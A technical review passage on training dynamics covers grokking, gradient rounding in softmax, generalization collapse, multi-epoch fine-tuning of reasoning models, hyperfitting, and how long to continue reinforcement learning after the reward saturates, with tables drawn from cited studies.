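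When a run first reaches full training accuracy, V_post is still unknown. Truong and colleagues' procedure for predicting the delay at that moment had a mean absolute error of 34.6% over 60 seeds. That is accurate enough to choose between budgets of 5,000 and 50,000 steps, but too rough to schedule the end of a run. Their theory also assumes that the solution with smaller weights is the one that generalizes. If the task has no such solution, the weights will shrink as predicted but test accuracy will stay low.

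Model size determines whether there is a delay at all. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the modular division table. For each size, they measured how many epochs it took to generalize and how many to memorize an equally large table of random answers. Small models took longer to memorize than to generalize, so they generalized with no delay, even when they had ample capacity to store the table. Larger models memorized much faster. Song and Ye's fitted formula for the memorization time is 12.07 × e^(11.1f) epochs, where f is the share of the model's capacity that the table would fill. This gives about 3,100 epochs for f = 0.5 and about 37 for f = 0.1.

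Grokking began in all ten seeds at roughly the model size where memorizing became faster than generalizing, though with a systematic offset. The fitted formulas predicted that no model size would grok consistently on tables for primes above about 168. For the primes 197 and 199, no model size tested showed a delay in all ten seeds. If a run is stuck after memorizing, a smaller model or a larger dataset may therefore help more than additional steps.

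Gning and Dohmatob analysed a simple model in which weight decay can do harm. Each input has one core feature, equal to the label (+1 or −1) multiplied by a small number ε, and many noise features unrelated to the label. The model multiplies the core feature by a product of two weights, adds a weighted sum of the noise features, and trains on squared loss. With 400 examples and 360 noise features, the noise matches about 90% of the variation in the labels by chance. The model learns this match quickly because the noise features are large. The core feature's contribution grows slowly, at a rate proportional to ε and to the fraction of the variation that the noise cannot match, here about 0.1. As it grows, it gradually replaces the noise.

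A test accuracy of 95% requires the core feature to supply about 83% of the target output. Without weight decay, the core feature eventually supplies all of the target output, so grokking doesn't need weight decay in this model. With weight decay λ, its final share is 1 − λ/(εq). If ε = 0.01, a weight decay of 0.00017 is enough to keep test accuracy from exceeding 95%, and a weight decay of 0.001 removes the core feature entirely. More weight decay shortens the delay in ridge regression, but too much prevents generalization here.

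The number of noise features relative to examples also matters. With 395 noise features for 400 examples, some combinations of noise weights settle very slowly, so test accuracy can stay low even after the model has learned the core feature. If there are more noise features than examples, the model can fit every label using the noise alone, which leaves no error to strengthen the core feature. When ε is small, test accuracy then stays at about 50% no matter how long training continues.

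Even a linear classifier trained without weight decay can generalize late. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, studied separable data whose maximum-margin boundary passes through the origin. If most of the examples nearest the boundary belong to one class, they push the classifier's bias term away from zero late in training, which shifts the boundary and can lower test accuracy. The bias approaches a fixed value while the weights keep growing, so the shift shrinks, but only as 1/log t, where t is training time.

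### Rounding can stop learning altogether

Some networks stay at chance on test data because the computer has rounded their gradients to zero. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, identified this problem in runs without weight decay. After the network reaches full training accuracy, the gradient points mostly in the direction that scales up all the logits, which eventually become too large for floating-point arithmetic to handle accurately.

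Let m be the correct class's logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the others. As with two classes, the gradient on the correct logit is then 1/(1 + e^−m) − 1. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. If e^−m is below 2^−24, adding it to 1 gives exactly 1. This happens once m exceeds 24 × log 2, or 16.6, and the computed loss and the gradient on the correct logit are then both zero. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, give the corresponding limits for other number formats:

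| Number format | Margin m at which the gradient rounds to zero | True loss at that margin |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 5.5 | 0.004 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 0.00000006 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | about 10⁻¹⁶ |

With logits of 9, −9 and −9, for example, the wrong classes contribute 2e^−18, or about 0.00000003. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding this to 1 gives exactly 1.

Prieto and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 and counted how many training examples the rounding affected at each epoch. Test accuracy stopped improving when the rounding set in. The rounding set in earlier on smaller training sets, which are easier to memorize. With 40% of the addition table, it set in before test accuracy had improved at all, so the run looked like pure memorization. Computing the loss in 64-bit arithmetic delayed the rounding and raised test accuracy on the larger training sets. When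 they artificially set the correct-class gradients to zero, generalization stopped in much the same way, which is strong evidence that the missing gradients were the cause.

"Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" proposes two remedies besides higher precision. The first, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax with x + 1 for positive x and 1/(1 − x) for negative x. The logits 9, −9 and −9 then become 10, 0.1 and 0.1, so the correct class has a probability of 0.98 and the gradient stays far from zero. Networks using StableMax grokked without weight decay on all three tasks tested, while their weight norm rose substantially, which is further evidence that grokking does not require the weights to shrink. The second remedy, an optimizer called ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient that only scales the logits. Networks trained with it generalized without the usual delay.

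Barron and colleagues corrected the standard loss by computing the gradient on the correct logit as −e^−m/(1 + e^−m), which is mathematically the same but avoids subtracting two nearly equal numbers. They also showed that the rounding can make a network lose some of the generalization it already has. While the gradients are close to zero, the running averages in Adam's divisor shrink. When an example's margin slips back below the limit, its gradient returns, and Adam divides it by a very small number and takes a huge step. On a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, one such update near step 1,250 cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%. With the corrected loss, test accuracy rose smoothly to 85%.

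Weight decay does not always prevent this. With AdamW, margins level off near log(1/ε), where ε is the optimizer's stability constant. At the default ε of 10⁻⁸, they level off near 18.4, just above the 32-bit limit, and Barron and colleagues saw repeated loss spikes. When ε was 10⁻⁷, which lowers that level to about 16.1, the standard loss settled without spikes.

Counting the training examples whose computed loss is exactly zero can therefore help in deciding whether to wait for a run to grok. If they make up most of the training set, extra steps probably won't help until the loss calculation is changed. The million-step run of Power and colleagues shows that networks can grok without such a change, but that run trained on half the table. Prieto and colleagues found that larger training sets allow more generalization before rounding stops the network from learning.

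### Runs that generalized and then lost it

Training for too long can also lower test accuracy. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers on 1,000 MNIST digits for 10 million steps (2 million epochs), using AdamW without weight decay and initial weights eight times the usual size. Test accuracy began to rise quickly after about 100,000 steps, peaked at around a million, and had fallen to about 50% by 10 million. Training accuracy stayed perfect throughout. Softmax rounding cannot explain the fall, because the network trained on squared loss in 64-bit arithmetic.

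Their 2026 paper adds the transformer trained on modular addition, whose average test accuracy fell from 97% in the grokking phase to 68% afterwards. Both networks stayed above chance, which is 10% for ten digits and under 1% for addition modulo 113, although the abstract describes both falls as a collapse back to chance. The transformer also retained the addition rule. Averaged over all pairs of numbers, its logits were still higher for the correct answer, and their components at the main frequencies were several times larger than at peak accuracy. But those frequencies now accounted for only about 12% of the energy in the number embeddings, down from 89%.

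Weight decay largely prevented the late fall in test accuracy on MNIST. With a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy dipped slightly after its peak and then held steady. Judging from these two tasks, the late fall is mainly a risk for very long runs without weight decay.

Prakash and Martin propose two warning signs that can be computed from the weights alone. One is the presence of what they call correlation traps. To find these, they randomly shuffle the entries of a weight matrix and compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix multiplied by its own transpose. A trap is an eigenvalue far outside the range predicted by random-matrix theory. Because shuffling destroys any pattern in the arrangement of the weights, a trap indicates that some individual weights have become extremely large. The MNIST network had no traps at its peak, but by the end its first layer had an average of 7.5, and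 one weight in that layer had reached about −14.8.

The other sign is α, an exponent that describes how quickly the large eigenvalues of the unshuffled matrix thin out. In Prakash and Martin's theory, the best value is 2, and a lower value indicates overfitting. On MNIST, the average α fell from 2.9 at the peak to 1.1 at the end.

Neither sign is reliable enough to stop a run by itself. The traps appeared as test accuracy began to fall, so they confirm the fall more than they predict it. A few also appeared in the MNIST network with weight decay, which lost very little accuracy. On modular addition, the average α rose instead, from 2.0 at the peak to 3.9 after the fall, and it had been 4.1 before the network grokked. A value near 4 could therefore mean that the network has not yet generalized or that it no longer does. Anyone with held-out data can detect the fall directly and, if they save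 regular checkpoints, go back to a network from before it.

### Signs that generalization is coming

*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) compares signals that might show a network is about to grok. The first, also called ILDR, is the average squared distance between class means in the last-layer features, divided by the average squared distance of examples from their own class mean. It resembles the inverse of the spread ratios used for neural collapse, but Golwala computed it on held-out examples, so memorizing the training set cannot raise it. This signal fires when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. The second fires when the weight norm drops below 75% of its value at that step, and the third fires when the size of a slow-moving average of the gradient has halved.

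| Task | Step at which held-out accuracy passed 95% | Distance ratio | Weight norm | Slow gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication modulo 97, mean of 8 seeds | 5,100 | 950 steps before | 450 after | 1,862 after |
| Division modulo 97 | 9,100 | 2,900 before | 700 after | 800 after |
| Composing permutations | 20,200 | 14,800 before | 12,600 before | 12,500 before |
| Modular arithmetic, 40% of the data | 3,000 | 500 after | 800 after | 700 after |

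The distance ratio gave advance warning in all eight seeds of the main test, with a standard deviation of 250 steps. The slow gradient's standard deviation was 3,532 steps, too variable to be a useful predictor. The weight norm usually changed too late to help, though on permutations it gave nearly as much warning as the distance ratio. The last row shows a weakness of the method, since the network had already grokked by step 3,000, when Golwala recorded the baseline.

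A rising ratio is a reason to keep training, but it does not indicate how much longer to continue. Golwala measured held-out accuracy 200 steps after the signal in five runs and found 35.2%, 31.6%, 36.5%, 7.1% and 99.3%. Stopping there would have saved 18.6% of the steps on average but missed most of the generalization in four of the five runs. Measuring the ratio once also takes as long as 25 to 41 training steps on these small models.

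Golwala also changed the training settings when the signal fired, over three seeds. Tripling weight decay moved the average grokking step from 5,567 to 5,000, and cutting it to a tenth delayed grokking to step 16,267. Golwala reports that the settings reverted after 500 steps, which is hard to reconcile with a delay of more than 10,000. The delay is about what one would expect if weight decay were driving the transition and the cut had lasted. Cutting the step size to a tenth prevented grokking in two of the three seeds.

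### Does grokking matter in ordinary training?

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that delayed generalization, or grokking, seldom occurs in practice. Studies typically find it on small algorithmic datasets, and the effect weakens as the dataset grows. They write that attempts to observe it in realistic settings have so far failed, and that researchers who produced it on other kinds of data did so by greatly increasing the size of the initial weights. Grokking also looks sudden partly because studies plot accuracy, while the loss changes more gradually.

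Much of the newer evidence supports them. Prakash and Martin's MNIST network had inflated weights and a sixtieth of the usual training images. Song and Ye found no consistent delay on their largest tables. Xu and colleagues conclude that grokking results from particular training conditions and can be avoided without fundamentally changing the model or the training algorithm.

However, Xu and colleagues list several reports of grokking in image classification and in large language models, and Prieto and colleagues suggest that it may be more widespread than results on arithmetic tasks would indicate. Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that some useful properties, including accuracy on data from outside the training domain, can keep improving after validation accuracy has levelled off. Language models trained by reinforcement learning on a single example can also keep improving after their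 reward saturates. These findings are a good reason to measure more than validation accuracy, but a weaker reason to expect a network with chance-level validation accuracy to recover, because in most of these cases the model already generalized reasonably well before the late gain.

A quick way to judge a particular run is to calculate how long weight decay would take to halve the weights. Fine-tuning a language model commonly uses a step size of 0.00002 and a weight decay of 0.01. At these settings, weight decay alone needs about 3.5 million steps to halve the weights, so a run of a few thousand steps will not grok through weight decay. In the small arithmetic networks, the product of step size and weight decay is 5,000 times as large, so halving the weights takes only 693 steps.

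Waiting is most reasonable when the dataset is small, an exact rule determines the labels, and the gradients have not rounded to zero. Even then, finding out whether the network will generalize from one long run takes a lot of compute. If the network can grok, adding a few percent more training data or trying several strengths of weight decay in short runs can shorten the delay severalfold. If held-out accuracy doesn't rise in any of these runs, it probably won't rise in the original run either.

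## Judging repeated training in language models

Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model that can often do part of the task already, so developers seldom see the chance-level test accuracy that makes grokking puzzling. They usually have to decide how many times to repeat a small, expensive set of examples. Validation loss is a poor guide for this decision, because it can rise steadily while the model's answers improve.

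### More passes over fewer examples

Many reasoning models learn from worked solutions that can run to thousands of tokens, usually written by a stronger model. Kopiczko and colleagues asked whether a fixed amount of training works better on many such solutions or on a few repeated ones. They updated the weights after every example, so 51,200 updates could mean one pass over 51,200 examples, 16 passes over 3,200 or 128 passes over 400. They trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, starting each run from the pretrained weights. The tests were two years of AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

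The table gives average test accuracy, with token accuracy on the training examples in brackets.

| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% (75.7%) | 15.0% (76.6%) | 8.4% (76.6%) |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% (84.1%) | 25.4% (84.2%) | 21.8% (88.5%) |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% (92.2%) | 33.4% (91.6%) | 29.1% (96.1%) |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% (98.0%) | 37.6% (97.7%) | 25.7% (99.9%) |
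| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% (100%) | 36.2% (100%) | 22.9% (100%) |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9% (100%) | 34.4% (100%) | 18.7% (100%) |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% (100%) | 30.4% (100%) | 12.4% (100%) |

Repetition more than doubled the accuracy of all three models. The researchers chose the step size that worked best for each model in a single pass, so the comparison, if anything, favours the single pass. After token accuracy reached 100%, Olmo3-7B's score stayed between 38% and 39%, while Qwen3-8B lost about 6 points between 32 and 128 epochs. Qwen3-4B had peaked at 8 epochs and ended barely above its one-epoch result.

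It would be easy to read the lower rows as the harm done by training past a perfect fit, but the number of examples halves from each of those rows to the next. A model trained on 400 examples may do worse than one trained on 6,400 simply because it has seen fewer problems. Another experiment by Kopiczko and colleagues helps to separate the two effects. They trained Olmo3-7B on mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-8B, with two different numbers of updates:

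| Examples | After 6,400 updates | After 25,600 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 25.4% (8 epochs) | 30.1% (32 epochs) |
| 1,600 | 22.1% (4 epochs) | 35.5% (16 epochs) |
| 3,200 | 17.3% (2 epochs) | 33.3% (8 epochs) |
| 6,400 | 10.6% (1 epoch) | 24.1% (4 epochs) |

In every row, accuracy rose when the model made four times as many passes over the same examples. Accuracy also rose with the number of examples, from 26.1% with 400 to 35.5% with 1,600 at 16 epochs, so some of the decline in the two Qwen models could come from the shrinking dataset. Neither table includes results for a single dataset trained far beyond full token accuracy, so it is still unknown how much harm the extra epochs do by themselves.

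Adding more examples helped only when the examples were good. With solutions from a much weaker teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, quadrupling the examples at 16 epochs raised accuracy only from 20.6% to 20.8%. Good examples did not need correct answers, however. When the researchers split Qwen3-8B's solutions by whether the final answer was correct, training for 16 epochs on 400 wrong solutions gave 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 23.4% for 400 correct ones. They suggest that the wrong solutions came from harder problems. The result also fits their broader suggestion that this kind of fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the model already had.

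### Much of the gain comes from finishing the answer

A model that never stops reasoning never gives a final answer, and the tests cut each response off at 30,000 tokens, three times the length of the longest training example. After one epoch, Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its responses. After 32 epochs it finished about 89%. Kopiczko and colleagues broke down the GPQA results for 198 questions with four attempts each:

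| Epochs | Finished | Correct, all attempts | Correct, finished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

The paper's main results give lower GPQA scores for these runs, 34.0% instead of 40.0% after 16 epochs, but show the same pattern. Accuracy tripled over all attempts but fell slightly among the finished ones, so on this test the model mainly learned to reach an answer. It may also have learned to reason better, because the questions that the one-epoch model finished were probably easier than average, and the 16-epoch model was nearly as accurate while finishing almost all the questions.

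Every update used one complete solution with one end marker, so the one-epoch run trained on as many endings as the 16-epoch run, and the number of endings can't explain the difference. Repeating the same endings somehow made the model finish its answers more reliably, and the researchers leave the reason as an open problem. Comparisons of epoch counts should include the share of finished answers alongside accuracy. If nearly all the gain comes from finishing, a remedy for unfinished answers that uses less compute might achieve much of it.

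### Token accuracy as a stopping signal

Kopiczko and colleagues recommend adding epochs until token accuracy on the training set stops rising. Token accuracy takes little compute to measure, and in Olmo3-7B it depended mainly on the number of epochs and very little on dataset size. A short trial on a few hundred examples could therefore be enough to estimate roughly how many epochs a larger run needs.

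The table of three models suggests stopping a little before token accuracy reaches 100%. Qwen3-4B did best at 96.1%, Qwen3-8B did best at 97.7%, and Olmo3-7B had gained nearly everything by 98.0%. Waiting for 100% would have lowered Qwen3-4B's score by about 6 points, though again with fewer examples. By the strict definition, the best Qwen checkpoints had not yet entered the terminal phase. Three models trained with one random seed are too few to set a threshold, so a sensible approach is to start testing saved checkpoints once token accuracy passes about 95%.

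Stopping these runs when validation loss began to rise would have ended them much too early. In Olmo3-7B, validation loss rose substantially with more epochs, and the model became more confident in predictions that differed from the held-out solutions, but benchmark accuracy also rose. A solution can be written well in many ways, and a model that strongly favors one of them has a high loss on a held-out solution written in another. Repetition also did not cause extra forgetting. Many epochs on 200 examples lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, less than the same number of updates on new examples.

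In repeated pretraining, the developer instead wants good predictions on new text, which validation loss measures directly. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, trained models with 336 million parameters from scratch on ten small collections of text and code. All ten reached their lowest validation loss within eight epochs. On Korean web text, the loss reached a minimum of 4.91 after about 4.4 epochs, then rose by roughly 2.5 by the end of the run, at about epoch 22. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones removed about a third of that rise but lowered the minimum by only 0.06, so it helps little if the developer would have stopped at the minimum anyway. Developers therefore can't use the epoch counts that suit reasoning examples to decide how many times to repeat a pretraining corpus.

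### Hyperfitting and repetitive text

Training a model to near-zero loss can also improve its open-ended writing. Pretrained models tend to repeat the same sentence over and over under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several models for 20 epochs on 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long, until the training loss was close to zero. They call this hyperfitting. Each model then continued 300 human-written texts from their first 32 tokens, and human judges compared each continuation with the original. The table shows how often the judges rated the model's version at least as good as the original when the whole text was 256 tokens long.

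| Model | Original, greedy | Original, random sampling | Hyperfitted, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 4.9% | 21.1% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 17.1% | 35.6% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 25.6% | 38.5% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 34.4% | Not tested | 52.4% |

The middle column is the fairer baseline, since developers usually avoid loops by sampling at random from the most probable tokens. Compared with that baseline, the 8-billion-parameter Llama gains 4 points instead of 17, and on texts half as long the gain disappears (50.1% against 50.5%). Hyperfitting is therefore mainly useful for long texts that must be generated deterministically.

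The models were not just copying the fiction they were trained on. Fewer than 2% of the texts shared a run of more than ten tokens with the training data, and blocking such runs barely changed the ratings. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's perplexity, which is the exponential of its average loss, rose from 13 to 103 on the human-written texts. The model gave its top-ranked token an average probability of 74%, up from 48%, and incurred a large loss whenever the human author had chosen another word.

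Carlsson and colleagues argue that the improvement in generated text is neither grokking nor double descent, because it appeared within a few epochs, while the training loss was still falling, and without weight decay. They concede that they can't prove the phenomena are distinct, since they had no validation measure suited to generated text.

If hyperfitting only made the model more confident, it could not break a loop under greedy decoding, because the most probable token would remain the most probable. In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) lowered the temperature of the original TinyLlama until its predictions were as confident as those of a hyperfitted copy. Temperature scaling does not change which tokens greedy decoding picks, so the share of distinct tokens in the original model's text stayed at 40%. The hyperfitted copy reached 68%.

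In a more informative experiment, Li and colleagues checked how the original model ranked the tokens that the hyperfitted model chose. About 61% were the original model's first choice, 26% ranked second to tenth, and 13% ranked lower. When they gave the original model a fixed boost for the 500 tokens whose ranks had risen most, its text became more repetitive. The new ranking must therefore depend on context, rather than simply favouring certain words.

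Most of the change was near the output. The hidden vectors of the two models stayed similar through the first ten of TinyLlama's 22 layers, and the distance between them jumped from 22 to 82 in the last layer. The vectors there also varied along many more directions than before. To test whether training the late layers was enough, the researchers applied LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices, to only the last five layers. This reduced the share of repeated word pairs in TinyLlama's text from 59% to 35%, compared with 33% for LoRA on all layers and 14% for full hyperfitting. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, full hyperfitting barely reduced the share (66% to 65%), while LoRA on the last five layers reduced it to 21%. The evidence for where the effect occurs is stronger than the evidence that full hyperfitting works in every model.

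Li and colleagues trained for 260 epochs, but in their tests on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the variety of the generated text nearly doubled by epoch 20 and typically peaked between epochs 80 and 140. A near-zero loss is no reason to continue training after that peak. Variety is also a narrow measure of quality, since a text can be free of repetition and still be false or incoherent.

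### Why reinforcement learning continues after saturation

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives each one an advantage,

A = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. When all the answers in a group are correct, every advantage is zero, so the reward provides no gradient.

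If a model has a 99% success rate and its answers are independent, the chance that a group of eight answers contains at least one failure is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%.

| Success rate | Groups of eight with at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 57.0% |
| 99% | 7.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% |

These groups are rare and become rarer as the model improves, but each one keeps its full weight. With one failure among eight answers, the failure has an advantage of −2.47 and each success has +0.35. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so these values don't depend on how reliable the model is on other prompts. In supervised training, by contrast, each example's gradient shrinks as its margin grows. Many GRPO runs also include a term that rewards varied output or one that keeps the model close to its starting point, and either can keep changing the weights when every answer is right.

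In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model could still learn from mathematics problems it had solved in all eight of its attempts. A problem with a 90% success rate passes this filter 43% of the time, so some of the problems still produced failures during training. Training on only these problems with ordinary GRPO raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 28.2% to 28.9% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 35.8% to 38.7% for Qwen3-4B.

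With the same problems, instructing the model to write two wrong solutions for each group raised the scores to 31.5% and 41.2%. The content of the wrong solutions mattered. Changing only the final answer in correct solutions also produced nonzero advantages, but both models did worse than under ordinary GRPO. Nonzero gradients after saturation are therefore weak evidence that the model is still learning anything useful.

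### Gains after one example is solved

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. Each batch contained 128 copies of the problem, and the model sampled eight answers per copy, so even a 99% success rate would leave about ten failures per step. One run used a problem about wind pressure on a sail, and another used a geometry problem.

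In both runs, training accuracy saturated before step 100, but test scores kept rising. With the sail problem, the average over six mathematics benchmarks rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With the geometry problem, it rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. The sail run continued past step 1,540, so the 3.4-point gain may partly reflect the choice of a good checkpoint.

After about 1,400 steps on the sail problem and 1,800 on the geometry problem, the model began to surround its correct working with unintelligible text in several languages. It did this only on the training problem. Its answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, stayed readable, and it scored 74% at step 1,860. Strange output on a training prompt therefore does not prove that the model has deteriorated elsewhere.

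Wang and colleagues distinguish these gains from grokking by removing parts of the training loss. With the reward term alone, the model reached 71.8% on MATH-500, and with weight decay added, it reached 71.4%. With weight decay and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, but no reward term, it reached 39.0%, close to the 36.0% it scored before this training. These results rule out weight decay as the explanation, but they don't fully separate the gains from grokking, because some networks grok without weight decay. A stronger reason to distinguish them is that this model was never at chance on the test problems.

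Exploration seems to cause the late gains. Without the term that rewards varied output, test scores improved little after about step 150. Adding it raised the average by 2.3 points, and sampling at a higher temperature added another 0.8. The same term, used without any reward for correct answers, raised MATH-500 accuracy from 36.0% to 63.4%, so most of the headline improvement on that benchmark did not require the model to learn from the problem. For many examples, Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the model learning the expected answer format, and they found the same when training on the full dataset.

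### Fast saturation as a warning

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reach a less hopeful conclusion in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained Qwen and Llama models on eight problems and defined saturation as the first step at which the training reward came within 1% of its highest value. They compared the gain up to that step with the largest further gain at any later step, both in percentage points.

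| Model and training problems | Saturation step | Test | Gain before | Best further gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 302 | MATH-500 | 29.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 170 | MATH-500 | 32.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 55 | MATH-500 | 10.8 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, graph puzzles | 150 | Quantum Lock | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, graph puzzles | 29 | Quantum Lock | 10.1 | 7.1 |

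Picking the best later step flatters the last column, so the small gains on mathematics are telling. (By the stated definition the column can't be negative, so the Llama figure of −1.9 must come from some other calculation.)

Rahman and colleagues interpret fast saturation as memorization. When they replaced a growing share of the correct answers with wrong ones, Llama's training reward on mathematics rose almost as quickly as before, which suggests that the model was fitting the answers whether or not they were correct. They also had another language model judge whether each response's reasoning supported its final answer. On mathematics, the reasoning supported Llama's correct answers much less often than Qwen's. Llama's responses were more varied, but much of the variety was in reasoning that did not lead to the answer.

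An intervention provides stronger evidence than these correlations. The researchers trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on worked solutions with full reasoning. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the training reward took longer to saturate and test scores rose clearly. When they fine-tuned on final solutions without the reasoning, reinforcement learning on eight problems did not produce these gains. Preparation before reinforcement learning therefore mattered more than extra steps after saturation could have.

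The puzzle results are an exception. Llama saturated at step 29 but still gained more on Quantum Lock than Qwen did, both before and after saturation. Fast saturation is a reason to check the test score and the reasoning, but it isn't enough on its own to judge the training.

### Can both findings be right?

Both studies trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics, but only one found sizeable late gains in that model, so the choice of model can't fully explain the difference. The amount of data explains part of it. Training on a single problem saturated before step 100, while training on eight took 302 steps. If general improvement takes several hundred steps in either case, more of it comes after saturation when there is only one problem. The gains before and after saturation then depend on how soon the model solves its training set, as well as on how much it learns.

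The choice of problem matters too. Wang and colleagues chose from problems on which training accuracy had varied a lot during an earlier run, while Rahman and colleagues drew problems at random across levels of difficulty. Late gains differed by a factor of about three even between the two problems Wang and colleagues chose. Exploration is another likely cause, since the late gains mostly vanished without the term that rewards varied output.

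The studies agree that Llama gains little from repeated training. In the one-example experiments, Llama-3.2-3B's average rose by only 1.5 points, compared with about 18 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. A model with extensive mathematical pretraining apparently has more useful behaviors that continued training on almost any problem can strengthen. When the reward has just saturated, a developer could reasonably try several hundred more steps on a well-prepared model with plenty of exploration. If the test score stays flat, Rahman and colleagues advise using the remaining compute to prepare the model better.

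### Average accuracy can hide lost solutions

Further training can also damage a model without changing its average test score. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem with success rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, and further training changes these rates to 50.9% and 0.1%. Average Pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, stays at 25.5%, but average Pass@256 falls from 96% to 61% because the model now almost never solves the second problem.

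Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found this pattern in a real run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on about 7,500 problems, with eight answers per problem. From epoch 5 to epoch 20, average Pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Average training success was 77% at the end, so the run as a whole had not saturated, but many individual problems had. The share of problems with seven or eight correct answers out of eight rose from 16% to 64% over the run.

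Their explanation is that training strengthens whichever correct solutions the model happens to sample, and it samples the common ones most. Once the model solves a problem fairly often, more updates on it can't raise its Pass@256, but they still concentrate the model on the approaches it already samples most. By their account, even one success in eight counts as fairly often, since a success rate of 1/8 gives a Pass@256 of practically 100%. That overstates the case a little, because a problem with a true success rate of 1% will show at least one success in 7.7% of groups of eight, and its Pass@256 is only 92%.

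To test the explanation, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong. On difficult benchmarks, Pass@256 then rose above the untrained model's. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower Pass@256, with larger drops as the number of successes increased. They also found that ordinary training made some previously unsolvable problems solvable, mostly early on, but made a larger number of solvable ones unsolvable. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when a model has learned to solve new problems.

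Stopping early recovered some of the lost solutions at a modest price. These results come from a version of training that gives less weight to correct answers:

| Test | Pass@1 after 5, 10 and 20 epochs | Pass@256 after 5, 10 and 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 74.0%, 75.6%, 76.5% | 96.6%, 96.0%, 94.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 36.3%, 37.3%, 38.5% | 77.4%, 74.9%, 73.7% |
| MinervaMath | 36.0%, 37.6%, 38.9% | 79.4%, 78.3%, 77.9% |
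| AIME 2025 | 9.1%, 10.2%, 9.7% | 53.3%, 56.7%, 53.3% |

On the first three tests, the last 15 epochs raised Pass@1 by 2 to 3 points and lowered Pass@256 by 1.5 to 3.7. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so its change in Pass@256 amounts to a single problem. The longer run is better for someone who will use the model's first answer, while the shorter run is better for someone who will sample many answers and check them automatically. With 256 attempts, a model can reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning, so Pass@256 probably overstates what it can reliably work out.

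Skipping problems the model already solves is an alternative to stopping early. When Chen and colleagues left out every problem with at least six correct answers out of eight and trained for the full 20 epochs, Pass@256 on OlympiadBench was 77.2%, close to the five-epoch result, and Pass@1 was 37.9%. On MinervaMath, the same rule gave a higher Pass@256 (80.8%) but a lower Pass@1 (35.0%) than stopping after five epochs.

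## Allowing for later training and other uses

Two checkpoints with equal test accuracy can differ greatly in how much their last-layer features reveal about an image beyond its class. This matters if someone later uses the features to recognize new classes, relies on the network to flag inputs unlike its training data, or trains it further on something else.

### Two breeds under one label

Suppose a network with two last-layer features learns to tell dogs from cats, and the dogs in its training set are beagles and poodles. An early checkpoint places beagles around (3, 1), poodles around (3, −1) and cats around (−3, 0). A later one places every dog at (3, 0) and every cat at (−3, 0). Both predict "dog" when the first feature is positive, and both are always right. A new linear classifier trained on the frozen early checkpoint's features can tell the two breeds apart using the second feature.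 At the later checkpoint, beagles and poodles have identical features, so the classifier can only guess.

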